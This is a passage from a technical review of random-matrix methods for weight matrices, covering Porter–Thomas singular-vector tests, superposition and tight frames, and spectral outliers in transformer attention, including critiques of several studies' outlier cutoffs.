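Very little noise is enough to produce this effect in a large matrix. Suppose training had determined every singular value of a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix, with the same density as the example bulk but no repulsion between neighbours. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to each entry would randomly shift each singular value by about 0.002, or twice the average gap. This should be enough to make the nearest-neighbour gaps follow the surmise, although the noise would make up only about 1% of the variance of the entries.

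Conversely, a small learned change does not remove the repulsion present in the initial weights, as the lazy network of Thamm and colleagues shows. When they subtracted the initial matrix, the gaps in the spectrum of the difference also followed the surmise, although the histogram of that spectrum did not follow the MP law.

The account by Aarts and colleagues is simplified, and *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes their argument as heuristic. In the second test by Aarts and colleagues, a 2 by 2 student matrix learns to reproduce a teacher. They had to add noise by hand because the natural batch noise fades as the student approaches the teacher. Repulsion from gradient noise may therefore be weak in some networks.

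Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, derived a related equation directly for the singular values. They assume that the noise is equally strong in every direction and, for the link to Dyson's theory, that the gradient of the loss is negligible. Real batch noise is not equally strong in every direction. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a matrix of rank one, so the noise from a batch of 32 lies in relatively few directions. Olsen and colleagues also found that the noise in their experiments was correlated with the other terms of the equation, which equal noise in all directions would not explain. Their forecasts tracked the top eight singular values of a CIFAR-10 network closely for about 300 batches and then began to deviate. This supports the equation early in training but does not test the gaps between singular values in the bulk.

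### The Porter–Thomas test

The singular vectors contain information that the singular values lack. If a matrix has independent Gaussian entries, each of its singular vectors is equally likely to point in any direction. The entries of a singular vector with length one and m entries then follow the Porter–Thomas distribution, which is nearly Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m.

Thamm and colleagues tested the singular vectors on the shorter side of each matrix, which are the right singular vectors in the convention used here. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, refined the p-values. Their version works as follows:

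1. For each singular vector, compute the KS distance D between its entries and the Porter–Thomas distribution.
2. Draw 50,000 random Gaussian vectors with m entries, scale each to length one, and compute D for each.
3. Take as the p-value the share of these random vectors whose D is at least as large as the observed one.
4. Average the p-values of neighbouring singular vectors, ordered by singular value, over a window of 15.
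5. Run the same procedure on random matrices to find the normal range of the averages.

The second step needs a simulation because normalization fixes the sum of the squared entries, so the entries are not independent. Normalized vectors fit the bell curve slightly better than independent draws do, so the standard tables would give p-values that are too high.

In most of the networks that Thamm and colleagues examined, only the vectors of the largest singular values deviated from the random-matrix prediction. This held for MLP512, MLP1024 and the first fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG19. In a convolutional layer of miniAlexNet, vectors at both ends of the spectrum deviated, but the matrix had only 300 singular values, which made the result less reliable. In the same test, the network trained in the rich learning regime had low p-values at both ends of the spectrum, while the lazy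 network's average p-values stayed near 0.5 throughout. Subtracting the lazy network's initial weights revealed deviations in the top singular vectors of the difference.

Staats and colleagues located the boundary more precisely in the first layer of MLP1024, a 3,072 by 1,024 matrix trained on CIFAR-10. The averaged p-values fell below the normal range for singular values above about 2.3, which made up 14.3% of the spectrum (about 146 values). A fit to the MP law put the upper edge of the bulk near 2, so the two methods roughly agree.

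The spiked model offers one explanation for the difference. Under Glorot initialization, the upper edge of the noise spectrum for this matrix is 1.93. If a learned component unrelated to that noise produced an outlier singular value at 2.0, noise would still make up about half of the squared length of its 1,024-entry singular vector. For an outlier at 2.3, noise would make up about a fifth. Singular vectors with singular values just above the edge can therefore contain a learned component and still pass the test.

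### Learned vectors that pass the test

The KS distance depends only on which values a vector contains, not on their order. Shuffling the entries of a vector that describes a pattern over an image's pixels destroys the pattern but leaves the p-value unchanged. A smooth, recognizable pattern can therefore pass the test if its values happen to have a bell-shaped distribution. In the first layer of MLP1024, the test covered the vectors over the 1,024 neurons but not the matching vectors over the 3,072 input values, where such a pattern would appear.

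A learned direction over neurons can pass for the same reason. If a feature involves every neuron to a different degree, and many small influences determine each degree, its entries may be close to Gaussian. A feature whose entries all had the same size and differed only in sign would fail despite involving every neuron, because D would be about 0.34, far above the cutoff of roughly 0.06 for 512 entries. A student network that exactly copied a random teacher would pass throughout, even though its weights were learned.

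The test detects vectors concentrated on a few neurons, but only if the concentration is strong. Suppose one neuron accounts for 30% of the squared length of a 512-entry vector and the rest is Gaussian noise. The expected D is then about 0.043, which is below the cutoff, even though that neuron's entry is 12 times the typical size. The inverse participation ratio, the sum of the fourth powers of the entries, is much more sensitive to such concentration. It is about 0.006 for a random vector of this length and about 0.093 for the concentrated one. Thamm and colleagues computed both measures and found that they agreed for the large singular values.

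Nearly equal singular values cause a different problem. If two singular values are exactly equal, rotating their vectors within the plane they span gives an equally valid decomposition. If they differ only slightly, a small change to the matrix can rotate the vectors by a large angle. A learned direction in the middle of a dense bulk can therefore be spread over many singular vectors, none of which looks unusual.

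For example, a direction that consists of one neuron in a layer of 1,024 might be spread equally over 100 neighbouring singular vectors. Each vector then has an entry of size 0.1 for that neuron. This is about 3.2 times the typical size, but a random vector with 1,024 entries often has one that large. Testing the 100 vectors together reveals the direction. If the vectors are random, the sum of their squared entries for a given neuron should be about 0.098, with a standard deviation of 0.013, but for this neuron it is 1. This check is useful wherever the gaps between singular values are small, though it requires choosing which vectors to group, and it still misses directions that involve many neurons.

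High p-values can also come from structure elsewhere in the matrix, so they don't show that a vector is unusually random. Staats and colleagues found average p-values above the normal range for many vectors in the bulk, probably because the entries of the top singular vectors in the trained network had means well away from zero. All the other singular vectors have to be perpendicular to these, which keeps their own means closer to zero than chance would. Random vectors with a mean of exactly zero have an average p-value of 0.74. Staats and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding a rank-ten matrix, whose entries came from a distribution with a nonzero mean, to a random 1,024 by 512 matrix. This raised the average p-value from about 0.5 to 0.71.

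The label-noise experiments give the clearest evidence that singular vectors can pass the randomness test and still carry learned information. Staats and colleagues shuffled 40% of the training labels, and MLP1024 still reached 100% training accuracy, so it had memorized the wrong labels. The p-values of the top vectors barely changed. Ablating singular values in these networks indicated that the memorized labels depended largely on the intermediate ones, whose vectors pass the test.

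### Many tests and the width of the window

Testing every singular vector requires a stricter cutoff, just as testing many matrices for outliers does. In a layer with 1,024 singular vectors, each p-value would have to be below 0.00005 to keep the chance of even one false rejection at 5%. Only two or three of 50,000 simulated vectors would fall beyond that cutoff, so estimating it reliably requires a much larger simulation.

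Averaging p-values over neighbours reduces the noise, but the result is not a p-value and has to be compared with averages from random matrices. Staats and colleagues found that these vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averages of 15 independent p-values would have a standard deviation of about 0.075, so the reported figure fits a window that reaches 15 vectors to each side, or 31 in total. Whether the window size refers to the total or to each side is worth checking before reproducing the test.

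With 31 vectors per window, a 1,024-vector spectrum contains about 33 non-overlapping windows. Even if the whole matrix is random, there is about a 50% chance that at least one window's average falls more than two standard deviations below 0.5. Overlapping windows share most of their vectors, so a chance dip can look like a region of structure. The long run of low averages at the top of the MLP1024 spectrum is much too wide to be a chance dip, but a short run in the middle of the bulk could be one. To set a suitable cutoff, one can simulate many random matrices, record the lowest window average in each, and take the 5th percentile of these minima.

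A window also blurs the boundary between learned and random vectors. If the learned vectors all have p-values near zero and the others average 0.5, the average over a window of 31 falls below 0.4 once the window contains seven learned vectors. Its centre is then still nine ranks inside the random part, so the method would count nine vectors too many, or about 1% of this spectrum. The window also hides a single learned vector deep in the bulk, because that vector lowers the average only from 0.50 to 0.48. Plotting the individual p-values next to the averages makes such cases easier to find.

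### The tests on transformers

There is much less evidence from transformers than from image classifiers. Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues tracked the weight matrices of a nano-GPT, a very small language model, through training (*Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, 2024). The squared singular values followed an MP distribution at the start and had additional structure alongside it by the end. This change in the distribution does not show whether the spacings between the values changed too, since the rich image classifier passed the spacing tests despite its many large singular values.

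In their later work on BERT, Pythia and Llama, Staats and colleagues compared the right singular vectors with the directions in which a layer's inputs vary, instead of using the spacing or Porter–Thomas tests. They ran text through the model, computed the covariance matrix of the inputs to a layer, and recorded each singular vector's largest overlap with any eigenvector of that matrix.

This comparison uses the data instead of the distribution of the entries, so it can detect a learned direction even when its entries look Gaussian. In a 768-dimensional space, the largest overlap for a random vector would be about 0.12. In one of BERT's up-projection matrices, the overlaps exceeded 0.5 for singular vectors outside the MP bulk and were considerably lower for those within it.

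A low overlap does not prove that a singular vector is random, because the measure compares the vector with only one eigenvector at a time. A singular vector that combined 100 eigenvectors equally would have an overlap of 0.1 with each, below the level expected by chance.

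## Whether many overlapping features can look like noise

The spiked model assumes that the learned part of W consists of a few strong components. Berlyand and colleagues read spikes as signal only if the structured part of the matrix has low rank relative to the layer's width, and they call this assumption a modelling device rather than a fact about trained networks. A network might instead store thousands of weak, overlapping components, and the spectrum of W would then depend on how they are arranged.

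### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Many researchers think that networks represent a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. A space with d dimensions can hold only d perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random unit vectors in 1,024 dimensions typically have an inner product, or overlap, of about 0.03. In superposition, a network stores more features than the space has dimensions, along directions that overlap.

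In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions to store them in. Their network compresses a list x of N feature values into d numbers, h = Wx, and reconstructs the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). In one experiment, it had to fit five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features, at right angles, when the features were always active, but stored more than two when they were rarely active.

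An active feature also produces small false readings for the features it overlaps with, an effect called interference. If features are sparse, meaning rarely active, few are active together and the false readings stay small. The ReLU and a negative bias b can then set these readings to zero. Without the ReLU, storing more than d features never reduces the error.

### Random feature directions follow the MP law

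Suppose a d by N matrix has one column for each feature, and each column is a random unit vector. Its transpose, which puts the longer side first, has n = N, m = d and entries with standard deviation 1/√d, so the singular values follow the MP law with edges at √(N/d) − 1 and √(N/d) + 1. For 10,000 features in 1,024 dimensions, the bulk runs from 2.125 to 4.125.

The bulk can be continuous even when the columns have different lengths. *Free Dynamics of Feature Learning Processes* (2022) reviews Marchenko and Pastur's original setting, a sum of outer products of random vectors with uniformly distributed directions and random lengths. Varying the lengths changes the shape of the bulk but doesn't by itself show which columns are meaningful.

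Every column in this example has a meaning, and a network could use all of them. If ten other features are active, the reading for a given feature is off by about √(10/1,024) ≈ 0.1, compared with a signal of 1. Shuffling the entries of the matrix would destroy all 10,000 features but leave the spectrum almost unchanged.

### A sum of many feature maps

Most weight matrices transform features rather than just listing them. A simple model is a d by d matrix that maps K input features to K output features:

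W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_K v_Kᵀ,

where all the u and v are random unit vectors. Each feature has strength 1. To find out whether one of them stands out, we can treat the others as noise. Their sum has entries with standard deviation √K/d, so the BBP threshold is √(K/d). If K is larger than d, the threshold is above 1 and no feature produces an outlier.

For d = 1,024 and K = 10,000, the threshold is 3.1, about three times the strength of any feature. As with a single hidden component, someone who knows the directions of feature j can still measure it, because u_jᵀWv_j equals 1 with an error of about 0.1.

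The sum is not quite the same as independent noise. The difference shows in the normalized second moment of the squared singular values, which is the average of ν⁴ divided by the square of the average of ν². For a square matrix of pure noise it is 2. For the sum of feature maps, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The average of ν² is K/d, because each feature contributes 1 to the total and the cross terms average out.
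2. The total of ν⁴ is a sum over groups of four features, each contributing a product of four overlaps. Most of these products average to zero.
3. When all four features are the same, the product is 1, which contributes K in total.
4. When the four consist of two matching pairs, the product can reduce to the squared overlap of two output directions or of two input directions. Each squared overlap averages 1/d, so these two kinds of terms contribute 2K²/d.
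5. Dividing K + 2K²/d by d, and then by (K/d)², gives 2 + d/K.

| Features K, with d = 1,024 | BBP threshold | Normalized second moment | Error in u_jᵀWv_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 | 12.24 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 1.0 | 3.00 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 2.10 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 9.9 | 2.01 | 0.31 |

With 100 features, the matrix has rank 100 and its other 924 singular values are zero, so it is easy to tell from noise. With 10,000 features, the moment is 2.10, compared with 2 for noise. That difference would be easy to detect, because the moment varies by only about 0.002 in an ideal noise matrix of this size. The bulk is also slightly wider, with an exact upper edge of 6.54, compared with 6.25 for an MP law with the same variance. About nine singular values lie between the two edges, but none of them corresponds to a particular feature. A single feature would need a strength of about 3.5 to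 stand out from this wider bulk.

Other irregularities in a real bulk have effects of the same size. The normalized second moment is also 2.10 for a pure-noise matrix whose rows differ in length by about 16%, and for a noise matrix with one outlier at about 1.8 times the edge. Removing outliers and using a norm-matched baseline would correct for both, but any remaining excess could come from correlated entries or a poor choice of σ. Even a genuine excess would show only that the matrix contains some structure, and would not identify any individual feature.

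### Closely packed directions have a flatter spectrum

Random directions overlap slightly more than the minimum possible. For N unit vectors in d dimensions, the sum of all squared overlaps, including each vector's overlap with itself, equals the sum of ν⁴ over the singular values ν, while the sum of ν² is fixed at N. The sum of ν⁴ is therefore smallest when all the singular values equal √(N/d), in which case the vectors form a tight frame. For the 10,000 directions in 1,024 dimensions, every singular value would then be 3.125 instead of ranging from 2.125 to 4.125.

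A matrix packed this efficiently has all its singular values inside the MP bulk, but their histogram is far too narrow for a random matrix. A test that only counts singular values above the upper edge would miss this.

Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks formed small tight frames. They trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and computed the dimensionality of each feature,

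D_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σⱼ (w_i·w_j)²,

where w_i is the direction of feature i, including its length. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and two features pointing in opposite directions have D = 1/2 each. The values clustered at fractions that correspond to regular shapes. If the vectors have unit length, each shape also has its own singular value.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions used | D of each feature | Singular value |
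|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1.15 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.22 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.41 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 1.58 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.63 |

A matrix built from such shapes in perpendicular subspaces has a few distinct singular values, each repeated many times, instead of a continuous bulk. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were partly a peculiarity of the toy network.

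### The frame operator

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) turned these observations into a theory centered on the frame operator F = WWᵀ, where the columns of W are the feature directions. Renumbering the features does not change F, and the eigenvalues of F are the squared singular values of W.

They illustrate it with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along the line perpendicular to it. F then has the eigenvalue 3/2 on the plane and 2 on the line, so its eigenspaces separate the two groups of features. They describe each feature by the share of its squared length that lies in each eigenspace, which they call the feature's spectral measure.

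Their main theorem says that if the dimensionalities D_i add up to the rank of W, every feature lies entirely in one eigenspace of F. The proof has three steps:

1. Define ℓ_i = w_iᵀF⁺w_i, where F⁺ inverts F on the directions it doesn't send to zero. The ℓ_i always add up to the rank of W.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, D_i is never larger than ℓ_i.
3. If the D_i also add up to the rank, then D_i = ℓ_i for every feature. This happens only if w_i is an eigenvector of F.

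The features therefore split into groups that lie in perpendicular subspaces, and each group forms a tight frame. Features in different groups do not interfere with each other.

Ivanov and colleagues checked the premise in 3,200 runs of the toy network, with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. In every run, the dimensionalities added up to approximately the number of dimensions. This is only weak support for the premise when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because random unit vectors then come close to the same total. For 1,024 random directions in 16 dimensions, the sum is 98.5% of the maximum, even though each direction is spread over all the eigenvectors. In 512 dimensions, random directions reach only 67%, so the wide networks are a stronger test.

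The toy features concentrated in single eigenspaces, but less so when they were very sparse. If features in language models are also very sparse, the tight frames may be less exact there. Ivanov and colleagues verified this concentration only in toy networks, and they say nobody has yet measured it directly in larger models. Computing a spectral measure also requires knowing the feature directions, and the columns of an ordinary weight matrix may not be those directions.

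### Feature geometry in language models

We know what each vector in a language model's output matrix stands for, because there is one for every token in the vocabulary. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) scaled these vectors to length one and measured the overlaps between them in the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models. The average squared overlap was roughly 1/d, where d is the width of the model.

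Random directions would give this result, but a tight frame would give almost the same one. With the roughly 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, the average squared overlap is 0.00130 for random directions and 0.00128 for a tight frame. Liu and colleagues describe their measurements as quite noisy, so the measurements can't distinguish the two. In their toy networks, the overlaps of the well-represented features mostly varied much less from pair to pair than those of random vectors, especially when all features were about equally frequent. Rare features were packed more tightly and overlapped more.

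A model doesn't come with a list of its features, so researchers estimate one with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to write each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) examined the directions in such dictionaries as a cloud of points. The eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix fell off approximately as a power law, more steeply than those of the activations themselves. If the directions were random, the eigenvalues would follow the MP law. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found the same power-law pattern in other dictionaries, with exponents between −0.54 and −0.72.

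If the eigenvalues in a 1,024-dimensional space fall as rank to the power −0.6, the largest is about 27 times the average, whereas under the MP law it would be 1.7 times the average for 10,000 random directions. The dictionaries are only estimates, and part of the pattern may come from how the autoencoders were trained, but real features are probably far from randomly arranged.

Correlations between features are a likely reason, since related features may share part of their direction. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 features belong to one topic, and any two of them have an overlap of 0.1. Their common direction has a strength of √(500 × 0.1) ≈ 7.1 and produces a singular value near 7.8, far above the edge at 4.125. This outlier reveals the topic, but the differences among the 500 features stay in the bulk.

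Other work also finds related features grouped together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that correlations shape how features are arranged, as with the months of the year. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that correlated data can produce clusters and cycles instead of the regular shapes, and that the arrangement also depends on the training objective. Some features need more than one dimension. In one layer of the language model Qwen 3.5, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) found that five dimensions were enough to capture most of its composite features, and that reducing them to one dimension loses the surrounding geometry.

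Nearly perpendicular feature directions are an assumption. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* (2026) proves that different features can point in almost the same direction and still be readable if the vectors used to store and read them can have any length. Different features must be nearly perpendicular only when all these vectors have lengths near 1.

### Features of unequal importance

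If some features are more important than others, the most important ones may still produce outliers. In a sum of feature maps in d dimensions, a feature stands out when its squared strength is more than 1/d of the combined squared strength of the features that count as noise. In 1,024 dimensions, that is about 0.1%.

Suppose the squared strengths of 10,000 features fall as 1/k, where k is a feature's rank by strength, so that the tenth feature has a tenth of the squared strength of the first. About 100 features exceed the limit if all the others count as noise. If we set the strongest features aside first and count only the weaker ones as noise, the number rises to roughly 290. This is only an estimate, because the theory assumes a small, fixed number of outliers. The reply is still right that outliers should appear, but about 9,700 features remain hidden, and together they hold more than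 a third of the total squared strength.

More important features, such as frequent ones, also need not have much longer vectors. When Liu and colleagues trained toy networks in which some features were up to 1,000 times as frequent as others, the feature vectors could all have lengths near 1. The most frequent features had slightly longer vectors and smaller overlaps with the others. However, the training method favoured this result, because it used a modified form of weight decay that pushes every vector towards length 1. When ordinary weight decay was strong, the networks represented only the most frequent features and shrank the rest to almost zero. An output matrix is closer to the first case, since none of the token vectors that Liu and colleagues measured had a length near zero.

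### The random teacher

In superposition, the matrix has a hidden arrangement that someone with the right directions could find. There is no such arrangement in the random-teacher example of Thamm and colleagues, because a perfect student ends up with its teacher's random weights. No statistic computed from the student's weights alone can distinguish them from an untrained matrix.

Knowing the initial weights W₀ does not reveal any structure either. The difference between the student's final and initial weights is the difference between two independent random matrices, so it also follows the MP law, with σ larger by a factor of √2. Comparing the final weights with W₀ would show that they had changed, but only the teacher or the network's accuracy would show that the student had learned.

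Thamm and colleagues present this example as a logical argument and did not test it experimentally. Few real tasks resemble a random teacher as a whole, but parts of a task can be arbitrary, such as which telephone number belongs to which person. Weights that store many such pairs may resemble the sum of random feature maps.

### What the spectrum leaves out

Multiplying the d by N feature matrix by a random N by N rotation replaces each column with a mixture of all 10,000 features. The singular values and the singular vectors in the d-dimensional space stay the same, so the spectrum does not show which set of columns is the meaningful one. Ivanov and colleagues make a similar point about heavy tails, noting that two models with similar spectra can differ greatly in how individual features are spread over the eigenspaces.

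Sparsity supplies the missing information, but it is a property of the activations. Suppose each of the 10,000 features is active in one input out of 1,000, with a value of 1 or −1, so that about ten are active at a time. The variance of the activations is then only about 10% higher along a true feature direction than along a random direction. The normalized fourth moment, which is 3 for a Gaussian distribution, differs much more: it is about 12 along the feature direction and 3.3 along the random one. This is because a single feature is almost always zero and occasionally large, which is very non-Gaussian, while the mixture of thousands of features along a random direction is nearly Gaussian. A covariance matrix contains only variances and correlations, so it does not show most of this difference.

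Methods that look for features therefore use activations as well as weights. Independent component analysis searches for directions with strongly non-Gaussian activations, often using higher moments. Sparse autoencoders rely on sparsity directly, by penalizing or limiting the number of dictionary directions used at once.

Once we have feature directions, we can use them to find connections in a weight matrix that looks like noise by computing u_iᵀWv_j for every pair of output and input features. In the sum of 10,000 feature maps, this value is about 1 for a true pair and varies around zero by about 0.11 for an unrelated one. But there are 100 million pairs, so around 150 unrelated ones would exceed 0.5. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such false connections interference weights and consider them a central problem for describing a model's circuits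 in general rather than for one input at a time. A later ReLU may discard the small signals these connections produce, so one has to run the network to find out whether they matter.

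## What the largest outliers in language model weights are

An outlier above the corrected edge lets us reject the baseline, but it does not show what the network learned. The same singular value can come from one very large weight, a row or column with a large norm, or a pattern across thousands of coordinates. In language models, some of the strongest outliers involve a few coordinates in the residual stream, and researchers disagree about whether these are useful to the model.

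### Sorting outliers by their singular vectors

A singular value gives only the strength of an outlier. Its two singular vectors show which coordinates produce it, and a few checks sort most cases:

1. Absorb the normalization scale into W. Most current models normalize each token's vector before a block reads it and then multiply each coordinate by a learned scale. Multiplying the weights that read a coordinate by its scale, and setting the scale to 1, leaves the output unchanged. Without this step, large weights may only be making up for a small scale.
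2. Plot the entries of both singular vectors and compute each vector's inverse participation ratio. Dividing 1 by this ratio gives a rough count of the coordinates involved. It is about 340 for a random vector with 1,024 entries and close to 1 for a vector with a single large entry.
3. Find out which vector lies in the residual stream. For the query, key, value, gate-projection and up-projection matrices it is the one on the input side. For the attention-output and down-projection matrices it is the one on the output side.
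4. If one residual-stream coordinate dominates, look for it in other layers. All blocks share these coordinates, so the same one can recur throughout the network.
5. Delete the dominant row or column and recompute the singular values.

| Left vector | Right vector | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| One or a few coordinates | One or a few coordinates | Very large individual weights |
| Many coordinates | One or a few coordinates | Long columns |
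| One or a few coordinates | Many coordinates | Long rows |
| Many coordinates | Many coordinates | A spread-out learned pattern, or a shifted mean |

In the 4,096 by 1,024 example with σ = 0.02, a typical column has length 1.28. If one column grows to length 5, the top singular value becomes 5.04, and about 98% of the squared length of its right singular vector lies on that column's coordinate. Deleting the column returns the top singular value to about 1.92. A learned component of strength 5 spread equally across all coordinates produces a similar singular value, 5.20, but deleting any one column hardly changes it.

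As with the long row in the norm-matching example, training may still have determined the column's direction, which appears in the left singular vector. The deletion test only separates outliers that depend on a single coordinate from those that don't.

### Outliers in eleven pretrained transformers

*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* examines the attention matrices of 11 models: BERT, RoBERTa, OPT-125M, three generations of LLaMA, Mistral-7B, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Phi-3-mini. Five of the models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. This makes the key and value matrices narrower, at 4,096 by 1,024 in LLaMA-3-8B compared with 4,096 by 4,096 in LLaMA-2-7B.

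The study reports that query matrices usually have the most outliers and that value matrices have far fewer under grouped-query attention. However, its cutoff for outliers is too low. The study divides the median squared singular value by 1 + 1/q and uses the result as the noise variance in the MP edge formula. For a square matrix, this puts the edge at 1.4 times the median singular value, but the edge for pure noise is at about 2.5 times the median. As a result, 31% of the singular values of a square noise matrix would count as outliers. The table compares some of the reported averages per layer with what the same rule gives for noise of the same shape.

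| Matrix | Shape | Outliers: reported / noise | Share of squared size: reported / noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, query | 4,096 by 4,096 | 1,519 / 1,290 | 88% / 72% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, value | 4,096 by 4,096 | 1,392 / 1,290 | 79% / 72% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, key | 4,096 by 1,024 | 341 / 138 | 75% / 25% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value | 4,096 by 1,024 | 219 / 138 | 43% / 25% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, value | 1,536 by 256 | 27 / 26 | 18% / 18% |
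| Qwen2.5-0.5B, value | 896 by 128 | 13 / 11 | 16% / 15% |

The number of outliers in the value matrices drops from 1,392 to 219, but in pure noise the change of shape alone would cause an even larger drop. The drop is therefore not evidence that grouped-query attention changes how values are learned. The key matrices of LLaMA-3-8B do differ clearly from noise, but the value matrices of the two smaller Qwen models are almost indistinguishable from it on these two measures.

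A second rule does not use the spectrum and flags every weight whose magnitude exceeds four standard deviations. In heat maps, the flagged weights form bands along certain rows of the query matrices and certain columns of the attention-output matrices. The rows correspond to particular attention heads. A normal distribution would produce about 34,000 such weights across the 32 query matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, but the study found 883,337. Its table of these counts instead lists 49,133 for the same matrices, which is the number of outlier singular values. The claim that query and attention-output matrices hold about 85–93% of the extreme weights under grouped-query attention is based on this table, so it is unsupported.

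LLaMA-3-8B scored 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. Zeroing the 883,337 weights, about 0.16% of the query weights, lowered the score to 49%. Zeroing 0.17% of the key weights lowered it to 44%, and zeroing 0.07% of the value weights lowered it to 61%. The largest query and key weights matter, although the study did not zero an equal number of random weights for comparison.

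A third rule measures the length of the row or column that belongs to each residual-stream coordinate. It flags lengths more than four standard deviations above the average, and a coordinate counts as persistent if the rule flags it in at least three layers. LLaMA-2-7B has 54 persistent coordinates and LLaMA-3-8B has 164. In LLaMA-2-7B, the rule flags coordinate 2533 in the query matrices of all 32 layers, in 12 key matrices and in 13 attention-output matrices. It flags coordinate 1512 in all 32 attention-output matrices but in only a few other matrices.

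If the lengths were normally distributed, chance would flag about one coordinate in every eight matrices of this size, and almost never the same one three times. Persistence is therefore the study's best-supported finding, and it does not depend on the faulty MP edge. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also identifies coordinate 2533, reporting that it and coordinate 1415 carry LLaMA-2-7B's massive activations, which are values up to a thousand times the average that appear on a few tokens.

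The study also zeroed every outlier singular value in Mistral-7B's attention matrices. MMLU fell from 63% to 27%, and scores on two tests of everyday reasoning fell to about chance. In the query matrices, this removed 37% of the singular values and 87% of the squared size, so the result is weak evidence about the few largest outliers. For comparison, the study zeroed an equal number of singular values below the cutoff, but in other models. This lowered LLaMA-2-7B's MMLU score from 46% to 33%.

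### Spikes in the query–key product

The product of the query and key matrices can have its own spikes. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics*, tracked these spikes while training 12-layer LLaMA-style models with 130 million parameters on 2.2 billion tokens. One model used ordinary attention, and the others used multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by compressing queries and keys into shorter vectors.

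The compressed variants differed in how they applied rotary embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating coordinates of its query and key. Jha and Reagen report that ordinary attention developed a strong spike within the first 5,000 steps, sharpest in a middle layer. A variant that applied the rotation before decompression had a similar number of spikes, but smaller ones. The "decoupled" variant, in which all heads share one rotary component, had almost none.

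These comparisons are unreliable because they use the MP edge of a single matrix for a product of two. With the scaling in the paper, the edge for ordinary attention is 4, but the squared singular values of a product of two square noise matrices with unit variance extend to 6.75. Pure noise would therefore exceed the edge by 2.75, which is more than the average excess of about 2 that Jha and Reagen measured after training. The variance of real weights is also much smaller than 1, and the method does not estimate it.

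Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The paper reports zero outliers for the decoupled variant, yet also reports that outliers account for a median of about 40% of its squared size. For the other compressed variant, it gives an inner dimension of 32, which allows at most 32 nonzero singular values, but reports 60 to 65 outliers per layer.

Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 26.89 with ordinary attention and 26.86 with the decoupled variant. If the decoupled variant has weaker spikes, then strong spikes were not necessary for good predictions at this scale.

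### Three phenomena with similar names

Researchers also use "outlier" for activations. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied cosine similarity, which measures how closely two tokens' vectors point in the same direction. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so they could compute each coordinate's contribution. In the later layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, one to five of the 768 coordinates dominated the sum.

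These coordinates are called rogue dimensions. In one XLNet layer, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. In the last layer, the top coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and found that the coordinates that dominated the similarity were not the ones whose zeroing changed the model's predictions most. To correct for the dominant coordinates, they standardized each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which made the similarities agree better with human judgements of word meaning.

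Later work separates two kinds of extreme activation. Both are different from a spike in a weight spectrum.

| Phenomenon | What is extreme | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimension | One coordinate of the activations | On most inputs, most often in the last layer |
| Massive activation | A few coordinates on a few tokens | Mainly on the first token and on punctuation, in the middle layers |
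| Weight spike | A singular value of a weight matrix | Independent of the input |

Rogue dimensions overlap with both kinds of activation. Their values are large on average, but Timkey and van Schijndel also found that they vary strongly with a token's position and with punctuation.

Massive activations often occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) uses the MP edge and the BBP threshold to study these sinks, but the spikes it analyzes are in the covariance of attention outputs across token positions. The weight spectrum does not have to contain a matching spike.

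### Outlier dimensions and frequent tokens

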